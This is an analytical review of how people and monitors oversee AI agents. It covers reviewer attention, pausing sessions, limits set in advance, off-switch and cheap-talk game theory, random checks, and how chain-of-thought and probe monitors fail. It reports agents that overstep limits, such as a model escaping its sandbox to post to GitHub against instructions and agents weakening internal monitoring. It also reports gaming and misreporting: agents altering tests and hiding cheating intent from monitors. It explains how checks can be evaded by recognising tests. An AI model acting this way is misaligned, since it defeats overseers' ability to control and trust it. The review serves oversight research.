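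All the agents in ReplayRCA make honest mistakes. An agent that has overlooked a policy may correct itself after reading it, but an agent with an aim of its own might read the policy and carry on. The scores therefore don't measure how well these supervisors would stop deliberate harm. The agents are also small models, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### Human attention

When a person does the monitoring, signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a problem. The person may have low *sensitivity*, meaning that harmful and harmless cases look alike to them. Or they may have a strict *criterion*, meaning that they require a lot of evidence before they act. If H is the share of harmful cases they flag and F the share of harmless ones, then

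sensitivity = z(H) − z(F) and criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer who flags 80% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones has a sensitivity of about 2.5. If the same reviewer becomes stricter and flags only 1% of correct refunds, the share of wrong refunds they catch falls to 56%. They now miss more than twice as many, though their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed.

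People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. Researchers have found miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* suggests that most of these misses occur because people require stronger evidence before they report a target, since their ability to tell targets from non-targets changed very little.

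Continuous monitoring may work differently. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants responded more slowly and missed more targets when targets were rare. A stricter criterion for reporting targets should also have reduced false alarms, but the experiments showed no reduction. Participants raised only one to six false alarms per session on average, so a small reduction could have gone undetected.

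Reading an agent's transcript isn't the same as searching an image, but wrong refunds are about as rare as the targets in cancer screening and baggage checks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of those targets well below 1%. A good monitor, such as the account monitor, can help by increasing the share of wrong refunds among the cases the reviewer sees. The wording monitor wouldn't help much, because only 2% of the refunds it flags are wrong.

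The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one helped people catch more rare targets. It added bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and people were told how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. A retailer could do something similar by mixing refunds known to be wrong into the review queue, but would have to accept more needless holds.

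Frequent false alarms and long stretches of good work can both make reviewers less careful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators get less practice as an automated system does more, which leaves them less prepared when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this irony to agents.

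### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people notice a coding agent's mistakes with and without a warning. They asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

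Participants readily found the defects that came with a warning, but they fixed a silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Even a person's confident approval was therefore weak evidence that the code was right. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it.

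The effect of a warning may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 50% of silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 9% when one correct task came in between. The 9% comes from only 11 tasks by six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). Seeing their results halfway through may have helped more. The share they resolved rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice could also explain this.

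Better displays don't necessarily make overseers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

An overseer also can't tell from an agent's accuracy how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

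### How developers oversee agents

Outside the laboratory, people may rarely watch AI agents as they work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its logs or reasoning. Some relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. The developers put more effort into setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent and reviewing the finished code.

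This may have been sensible, since the developers usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some also found that intervening didn't work. One said that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so they had to stop it, change the instructions and start again. But many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, although Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their plans.

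Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now work for much longer without help, so a glance at the logs covers less of what they do. Developers may also have changed their habits since.

### Pausing a session

Pausing an agent can leave its work intact, while correcting one that was doing well can derail it. OpenAI chose pausing for a long-running model whose internal use it had suspended after unexpected failures. In July 2026 it described a monitor that reviews the model's whole run for signs that it is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

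The monitor looks at whole runs because a series of actions can be unacceptable even when each one looks harmless. In one earlier case, the model had been told to post its results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Pausing the model at any time in that hour could have prevented the post.

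Vasudev and colleagues use d for the share of successes lost by intervening. A pause that the user can undo should make d very small. If the household agent had kept its recovery rate of 12% but lost only 1% of its successes, the failure rate needed to justify intervening would have dropped from 82% to about 8%. This assumes that the session resumes exactly where it stopped and that someone is there to resume it.

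The pause also leaves the final decision to a user who wants the task finished and may be tired of alerts. If that user resumes the session without checking, a correct alarm has no effect. OpenAI doesn't report how often users resumed sessions that should have stayed paused. It made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to reduce needless interruptions.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But it acknowledges that the model didn't always attempt the same action again, because of randomness and imperfect reconstructions. A rerun without harm could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model never attempted the action. Canale and Soulis reduce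 this problem by restoring the exact state and also rerunning the original action.

### Limits set in advance

If people miss warnings, and their corrections can backfire, an overseer might do better to decide beforehand what the agent may do. For example, a retailer could require approval for any refund to an account that doesn't match the order. This rule would apply whether or not a reviewer was paying attention, and it wouldn't depend on detecting the agent's intentions.

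Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that some harms can't be handled by reacting to an agent's actions. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a professor's correspondence an hour. If the professor approves each action, she loses the benefit of having the agent. If she reviews only the overall pattern, she may discover a problem after the damage is done.

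Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Most of the declined requests are from students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would never have approved this pattern, but even a perfect monitor of individual actions would have missed it, because no single refusal justified an alarm. The problem was the priority the agent gave to students. Only the professor could have set that priority, and she needed to do it before the agent started.

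Baum and colleagues want the overseer to write down four things in advance: the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. The overseer then inspects what the agent did and revises the document. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already did some of this, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. But others felt they had little real control, and one said that agents sometimes ignored instructions.

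The last item on that list again depends on warning signals. Baum and colleagues suggest that an agent hand over to a person when it is uncertain, when a situation is new, when the stakes are high or when its behaviour is drifting. A program can check some conditions exactly, such as whether a refund exceeds $100, but it can only estimate uncertainty, novelty and drift, so these triggers will produce misses and false alarms like any other monitor. The person who receives the case will also still have limited attention. Baum and colleagues accept this, and present advance limits as a complement to reactive oversight.

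Nobody can write every limit in advance either. The professor may not realise she needs a rule about students until she sees the pattern of refusals. She can then have the agent ask her before it declines a second student in the same week. Applying that rule only requires counting refusals, without judging the agent's intentions. Baum and colleagues also concede that documents and inspection schedules can create an illusion of control if nobody uses them to change what the agent does. They think a high-risk system should not be deployed until it can meet their conditions for effective oversight.

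Limits also need enforcement. OpenAI's model disobeyed a clear instruction about where to post its results and got around a sandbox meant to keep it from posting elsewhere. An overseer who relies on limits still needs a signal that the agent is testing them. That signal is easier to interpret than most, because repeated attempts to get around an explicit limit are harder to explain innocently than messages that merely sound hesitant.

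## Signals an AI system can choose for its own ends

Repeated attempts to get around a limit are a useful signal only while the agent doesn't adapt to being watched. A monitor's error rates can change once the agent knows how the overseer will respond, but the calculations so far treated them as fixed, like those of a medical test. Suppose the retailer pauses every refund that its agent describes as uncertain, and the agent earns a reward for each ticket it closes. The agent then does best by describing every refund as certain, so its descriptions have a likelihood ratio of 1.

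Game theory studies choices like this, where each party's best action depends on what the others do. Its main tool is the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. The simplest games to start with are those in which the AI system and the overseer share a goal. Even in these games, the AI system doesn't always give the overseer a chance to intervene.

### Asking before acting

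*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act immediately, propose an action and wait, or switch itself off. Acting immediately bypasses the human, for example by disabling the off switch. If the robot waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot and the human receive the same payoff, which depends on the action's value to the human.

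| Robot's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U, but the robot doesn't. When the robot proposes an action and waits, it deliberately sends an advance signal and gives the human time to respond.

Suppose a correct refund is worth $5 to the retailer, a wrong one costs it $100, and the agent estimates a 1% chance that this one is wrong. Paying immediately is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = $3.95 on average. Waiting for a reviewer who never makes a mistake is worth 0.99 × 5 = $4.95, because the reviewer stops the wrong refunds. Asking is therefore worth $1 more on average, even though the agent is 99% sure the refund is correct.

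Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the action's utility is positive, and because the two share a goal, the robot has no reason to avoid learning this.

This works only if the human's decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth an average of acting and switching off, so it could never beat the better of the two. Real reviewers fall between these two extremes. Suppose a reviewer stops a share r of wrong refunds and a share f of correct ones. Asking gains r × $1.00 and loses f × $4.95, so it is worthwhile only if r/f is above 4.95. An alarm needs the same likelihood ratio to justify a block at these costs and this base rate. The reviewer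 is in effect the agent's monitor, and the agent should submit to review only if the reviewer's objections are strong enough evidence that a refund is wrong.

A robot that is certain about U gains nothing from asking, and it loses by asking a human who might get the decision wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

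σ² × S − |μ| × P.

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and P is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A more uncertain robot gains more from a human whose decisions track U. The researchers conclude that designers should make AI systems suitably uncertain about their objectives.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models the human as the sender of signals. The human states preferences between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses them to estimate what the human values. Because the robot serves the human's interests, the human has no reason to deceive it. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the human, but robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes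 did.

Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking the human has any downside, a robot that is certain about the human's values never asks them, even if the human makes no mistakes. They interpret every failure to defer as disabling the off switch. This interpretation is too strong for most agents, since an agent that sends a refund without asking hasn't prevented anyone from stopping it later.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

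The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, but a reviewer has rarely read everything the agent has read. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still gives the human and the robot the same goal.

In one example, a human wants to delete some files from a computer that runs either version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the human knows which version it runs. The AI has code that works properly on just one of the versions, and the human doesn't know which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

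| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running the code. On a 1.0 computer, the human expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses. On a 2.0 computer, the human expects +2 and agrees. The overall average payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the AI asks only about the 2.0 code and runs the 1.0 code without asking, where the worst result is −1. The human can then infer from a request that the AI has the 2.0 code. A human with a 2.0 computer agrees and gets +5, and a human with a 1.0 computer refuses and gets 0 instead of −5. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

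An AI that shares the human's goal completely may act without giving a perfectly rational human the chance to stop it, so an overseer can't treat every unannounced action as a sign of bad intent. Requests are also more informative when the AI doesn't make them about everything.

Garber and colleagues argue that behaviour can be worrying even when it gives the human the highest payoff, because the payoffs may not capture everything the human cares about. For example, someone who values having the final say loses something that the table leaves out.

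Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the human sees only the first digit, the AI asks every time and the average payoff is 1. When the human sees the full version number, the AI asks about only one of its two types of code, but the average payoff rises to 4/3. The extra information lets the human make a finer choice about that type, as long as every request is about it.

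The problem goes away if the AI can tell the human which code it has. The AI can then always ask, and the human runs the code only if it matches the computer, so the average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to report everything it has observed can always defer without lowering the payoff.

Garber and colleagues prove that adding a message to a limited channel can instead make an AI defer to the human less. Suppose the AI might observe any of three situations but has only two messages. It can use them to distinguish the two situations where the human's judgement matters most. If it also asked in the third, it would have to reuse one of the messages, which would make that message less clear, so it may do better to act alone. In the paper's example, always asking does just as well, but a small increase in one of the payoffs makes acting alone strictly better.

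This gives the retailer a reason to let the agent attach its evidence to an approval request. If the form has only "routine" and "unusual" boxes, even a well-meaning agent might do better to skip some requests.

### Warnings that change nothing

An AI may also stay silent because it expects the human to ignore its warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf's bracket is giving way, but the operator can't see this from the floor. The grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't.

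The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so the grab looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49. The operator would stop the robot only if that chance were above the C/(C + L) threshold, which is 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%. If the operator treats a request as routine and keeps the 30% estimate, the robot would lose 100 by asking and get permission anyway. It therefore doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

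If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, a request raises the operator's estimate of the chance of danger from 30% to 100%. An operator who cares about the damage then stops the grab. In Tong's model, the robot puts the chance that the operator will stop it at 50%, because it doesn't know the operator's priorities. The average gain is 0.30 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96.

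The robot and operator have the same goal throughout, so better intentions wouldn't help. Tong recommends making requests credible, for instance by keeping them scarce. The operator could also learn over repeated rounds, either from accidents or from a robot that keeps asking despite the drawbacks.

The failure depends on Tong's assumption that the operator doesn't learn from the request itself, and the paper doesn't test this on people. The assumption is plausible for operators who receive many routine requests, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that appeared among routine ones.

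### Cheap talk

Communication is harder when the agent's goal differs from the overseer's. If an agent can write any plan it likes and then do something else, the plan is what game theorists call cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey. In their model, a sender knows a number that matters to both parties, and a receiver reads the sender's message and then chooses an action. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the number.

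Lecture slides from Columbia University derive the intervals for a standard case that can be adapted to oversight. In the adapted version, a task's risk, m, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. The overseer chooses a level of scrutiny. The agent's ideal level is m and the overseer's is m + 0.1, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen level and their ideal.

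Suppose an agent knows how risky its next action is, and the overseer knows only that the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent wants a level of scrutiny equal to the risk, while the overseer wants a level 0.1 higher. If the overseer believed exact reports, the agent would understate every risk by 0.1 to get its preferred level, so the overseer can't trust them. But the agent can credibly report "low" for risks below 0.7 and "high" for risks above it. The average risk is 0.35 after a "low" report and 0.85 after a "high" report, so the overseer responds with scrutiny levels of 0.45 and 0.95. Because 0.7 is halfway between those levels, the agent prefers 0.45 when the risk is below 0.7 and 0.95 when it is above, and has no reason to lie.

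If a is the difference between the two ideals, the boundaries between intervals satisfy

mᵢ₊₁ = 2mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁ − 4a,

so each interval is shorter than the one below it by 4a. When a is 0.02, the agent can credibly distinguish up to five levels of risk. When a is 0.1, it can distinguish two, and when a is 0.25 or more, its reports convey nothing. Sobel and Crawford prove more generally that messages can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer. An agent whose goals differ somewhat from the overseer's may thus be able to reveal the direction of its action credibly, but not the details.

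Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If the sender and receiver have identical interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one party's gain is always the other's equal loss, every equilibrium gives both the same payoffs as "babbling", in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Any message that helped the receiver (the overseer) would hurt the sender (the agent), so the sender would choose a different one.

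Complete opposition is a strict condition, because one party's gains must exactly equal the other's losses. According to the notes, the result doesn't cover parties who merely rank the options in opposite orders. Shared interests don't guarantee honest communication. If the overseer ignores every message, as Tong's operator does, the agent has no reason to choose its messages carefully.

Overseers can reduce their dependence on cheap talk by verifying what the agent tells them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one end of a continuum, where lying does not directly make the sender worse off. At the other end, the receiver can verify every statement, so the sender can withhold information but can't lie. An overseer who checks only some statements is between these two ends.

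### Random checks

Suppose the refund agent can falsely claim to have verified a customer's identity. The false claim gains the agent 10 if nobody checks it and costs the agent 50 if somebody does. If the overseer checks claims at random with probability q, lying is worth, on average,

10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q.

This is negative when q is above 1/6, so checking slightly more than one claim in six makes honesty the better choice. The overseer can then rely on the unchecked claims too, which accounts for most of the saving. In general, q must exceed gain / (gain + penalty), which has the same form as the threshold for blocking an action.

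The calculation assumes that the agent weighs average gains against average losses and knows roughly how often the overseer checks. The penalty must also matter to the agent, and being shut down or retrained matters to an AI system only if it interferes with what the system is trying to achieve. Even a heavy penalty won't deter a lie that is valuable enough. With a gain of 1,000 and a penalty of 50, the overseer would have to check more than 95% of claims to deter lying.

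The overseer also has to check more claims if the checks miss some lies. If a check exposes only half of false claims, the overseer has to check one claim in three to deter this agent. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. A reviewer who detected lies at that rate couldn't deter the agent even by checking every claim.

The agent must also be unable to tell which claims the overseer will check. Suppose the overseer checks 20 of every 100 claims, which is above the one-in-six threshold, but the agent recognises 10 of those checks in advance and tells the truth in those cases. The overseer then checks only 10 of the other 90 claims, or 11%. This is below the threshold, so the agent gains by lying in all 90. Some models can recognise tests, and this ability weakens deterrence as well as distorting safety measurements.

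If the checks deter every lie, they will find nothing, and an overseer trying to save money will be tempted to stop checking. An agent that expects this has a reason to start lying again. The overseer therefore needs to commit to a rate of checking and keep to it even when the checks find no lies.

### When information hurts the overseer

A signal that takes no effort to obtain can't hurt an overseer acting alone, but it can when someone else adapts to what the overseer knows. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that even private, truthful advice can leave its receiver worse off.

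In their example, the world is equally likely to be in state A or B. A defender guesses the state or declines to guess, and at the same time an attacker chooses L or R. Each cell of the table lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
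| Defender guesses incorrectly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without advice, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and chooses R, which gives the defender 3. Now suppose an AI adviser privately tells the defender the true state, and the attacker knows about the adviser but not what it reports. The defender will guess correctly, so the attacker switches to L, and the defender gets 2 instead of 3.

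The advice helps the defender whichever option the attacker chooses. The loss comes entirely from the attacker's switch from R to L. The defender can't undo this loss by promising to ignore the advice, because once the attacker has chosen L, a correct guess is worth 2 and declining is worth only 1. To get back to 3, the defender would have to make receiving the advice impossible and make sure the attacker knew it. Mattsson and colleagues note that the adviser could get the same result by committing in advance to stay silent. They trace the general point, that information can have negative value in strategic situations, to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work.

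Public information can do more damage. In another of their examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 either way. Suppose an adviser can publicly prove that the defender is strong, and does so whenever it is true. The attacker then stays away from a strong defender, who gets 3. But the attacker takes silence to mean that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which gives a weak defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5.

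If a company shows its agents proof of monitoring only on the systems where monitoring works, an agent that wants to avoid detection could infer that the other systems are unmonitored. The company might do better to monitor all its systems, or to adopt a firm policy of not revealing which ones it monitors.

Mattsson and colleagues chose payoffs that produce such losses, so their examples show that the losses are possible but not how common they are. An agent's knowledge of a monitor can also help the overseer, for example when random checks deter lying. Before deploying a monitor, the overseer should therefore work out what the agent would gain by changing its behaviour once it knew about the monitor, and whether that change would help or harm the overseer.

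### Whether present models behave like these players

Three findings make it unlikely that most of today's language models routinely work out how an overseer will respond and choose their signals accordingly. Qwen3.5-9B often chose wrongly even when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told it how bad an error was. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested could barely predict their own behaviour, and Anthropic found no hidden goals behind its three security incidents.

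But training can produce the same pattern without the model calculating anything or knowing how often it is checked. Suppose a developer trains the refund agent with a reward of 10 for each unchecked false claim and a penalty of 50 for each one caught. If the developer checks 10% of claims, false claims earn an average of +4, and training makes them more common. At 20%, they earn an average of −2 and become rarer. OpenAI's result with penalised "bad thoughts" fits this account, since the model could have learned to hide its intent simply because hiding it earned more reward.

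Garber and colleagues note that their results apply to any learning algorithm that finds the optimal strategies, and that other algorithms may behave differently. In the file-deletion game, for example, a program could discover by trial and error that running the 1.0 code without asking brings the highest reward. Training a large model doesn't guarantee that it will find the optimal strategy, so the games are better for identifying what a training setup rewards than for predicting what a particular model will do.

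A model that has learned a habit of truthfulness might stay truthful after checks stop, whereas an agent that calculates whether to lie would start lying as soon as it learned they had stopped. If a developer doesn't update a model after release, penalties for its lies can't train it to stop. Random checks on such a model still find false claims, but they deter it only if it knows about the checks and takes them into account.

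The objection is much weaker when people choose the signals. A customer who wants an undeserved refund, or an attacker who plants instructions for an agent to read, can learn what triggers an alarm and adapt. An overseer who expects such people has to treat any signals those people can influence as strategic, even if the agent has no aims of its own.

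## Signals weakened by training pressure or tampering

People who learn what triggers an alarm are only one reason a signal may stop working. The retailer's monitors could lose their value in four ways:

- Training pressure: the developer rewards the agent for giving off clean signals, and it learns to do so whether or not its refunds are correct.
- Measurement tampering: the agent interferes with the monitor, the records it reads or the alerts it sends.
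- Planted content: an outsider puts misleading text where the agent or the monitor will read it.
- Drift: the agent changes for some unrelated reason, and the monitor no longer fits it.

### Goodhart's law for signals

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026).

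If the developer penalises the hesitant phrases that the wording monitor flags, the agent can avoid the penalty either by making fewer doubtful refunds or by using fewer hesitant phrases. Both work equally well, so training favours whichever is easier to learn. If changing the wording is easier, the monitor stops raising alarms while the agent keeps making wrong refunds.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) formalizes this problem. Let G be the real goal, M the measure and ξ the discrepancy between them, and suppose a developer keeps only the models with the highest M. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme values of ξ, a very high M mostly reflects a high G, so selecting on M still works. As extreme discrepancies become more common, selection enters a "weak" regime, where pushing M higher doesn't improve G. In the "strong" regime, it makes G worse, so the models with the cleanest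 records are worse than those with good records.

### The March 2025 experiment

OpenAI gave the first clear demonstration of this effect on written reasoning in March 2025. Its agents received partly written programs and had to make the programs' tests pass. Some learned to cheat by doing this without solving the problem. They often wrote in their chain of thought that they were going to cheat, and a second model, GPT-4o, was good at catching the cheating.

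The researchers then used the monitor in training, lowering one agent's reward whenever its reasoning triggered an alarm. This agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. But the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating, because the agent's reasoning before it cheated now read like ordinary debugging. An overseer who relied on the alarms would have concluded that the agent had nearly stopped cheating.

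In this experiment, the monitor had access only to the agent's reasoning. A monitor that also had access to the code changes might have caught some of the hidden cheating. OpenAI still recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning of its most capable models, and advised extreme caution with light pressure, because developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

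### What later work confirmed and qualified

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reproduced the effect in a much smaller model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen on maths problems with a deliberate loophole that gave any negative answer full marks. They also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning while still exploiting the loophole. Adding a reward based on mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another, reduced this exploitation and made the model's reasoning more transparent.

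Activation probes can fail in the same way, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that the failure is avoidable. The researchers took models that comply with harmful requests, used a probe to score their activations for harmfulness, and penalized high scores during training. With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero but the answers stayed harmful. Updating the probe after every training step made the answers much less harmful. In a separate experiment, training against updated probes for dishonesty raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

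The fixed probe's output no longer tracked the property it was built to detect, but new probes fitted to the trained models from scratch could still detect harmfulness (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (0.98 to 0.99) about as well as in the original models. This is evidence against the view that developers should never train on such signals, a practice the writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called "the most forbidden technique".

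Updating the harmfulness probes used 1,500 labelled answers, and an overseer may have no such labels for rare harms. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright but often changed the subject or produced garbled text, so part of the improvement came from useless answers. The researchers leave open whether the method would still work under stronger training pressure.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simpler probes became unreliable as responses grew longer during training, so the researchers chose a probe whose score depends less on length.

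Developers have also applied this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of the graders scoring several recent models during training could read the models' chains of thought. It found that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and says its evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

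The remaining concern is about changes too narrow to show up in the score. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marks down only those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it would penalize about 15 runs in a million. Training is large enough that even this could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely, at perhaps 3%. If it did happen, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a damaging action it was about to take, and the overseer would mainly lose evidence about the model's aims.

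### Measurement tampering

An agent with tools may also be able to change the measurements themselves. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that alters several measurements at once so that they all indicate success even though the intended outcome hasn't happened.

Suppose the retailer judges each refund by the agent's closing note, the ticket's status and a confirmation in the order record. If the agent can write to all three, they can all look right even when the refund was wrong. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the measurements look right and so is the outcome.

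The cases fall into two sets. In the trusted set, people understand what the system did well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes wrong. The task is to build a detector that separates real from fake positives in the untrusted set without knowing the true outcome of any case there.

Detecting tampering is hard because "the refund was correct" and "all three measurements look right" are either both true or both false in every trusted case. A detector trained on those cases could learn to track either one, but only the first helps detect tampering. Roger and colleagues hoped to use the model's internal representations, because a model that can predict altered measurements may also represent the fact that they were altered.

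"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" introduces four sets of test cases. In one, short programs might remove a diamond from a vault, and three readings indicate whether it is still there. In 40% of the 20,000 untrusted training programs, all three readings correctly indicated that the diamond was there. In another 10%, all three indicated this falsely, so one in five fully positive sets of readings was wrong. The paper's detection techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four sets but fell short of the best achievable scores.

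The researchers wrote those discrepancies themselves, since no AI system had tampered with anything. Developers have since seen agents tamper. OpenAI's 2025 coding agents altered the tests that measured their work, one of the examples Roger and colleagues had given. The Straits Times reported that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

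Developers also now look for related behaviour in evaluations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra defines "oversight gaming" as reasoning about how one is being graded or monitored, and then acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation result is supposed to mean. OpenAI counts only cases where the model writes this reasoning down, so a model that gamed oversight without writing down its reasoning would score as well as one that never gamed it.

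### Planted content

A language model receives its instructions and data as a single stream of text. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *Composable Trust for Language Models* that nothing inside the model's generation can therefore keep untrusted text from steering it. A customer's message could influence both the refund agent and any language model that monitors the transcript. The message could suppress a true alarm by making a wrong refund look routine, or cause false alarms by making correct refunds look suspicious.

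The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one attack combined conventional software flaws with hijacking of the agent, got past various AI-based protections, and succeeded about half the time. This is the success rate of the whole attack, not the rate at which any single monitor missed it.

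### Drift

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured how a probe's accuracy changes during training when the model is not trained against the probe. Each prompt contained several pairs of names and tasks, followed by distracting words and a question about which task belonged to one of the names. They used the probe to decode the correct task from the model's activations. As Olmo-3-7B went through reinforcement learning on coding, the accuracy of a probe fitted once fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. A probe refitted to the later model reached 79.2%.

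Refitting the probe to the new model recovered only about half of the loss, so the information itself may have become harder to read. This probe detected something harmless, and a probe for harmful actions could degrade faster or slower.

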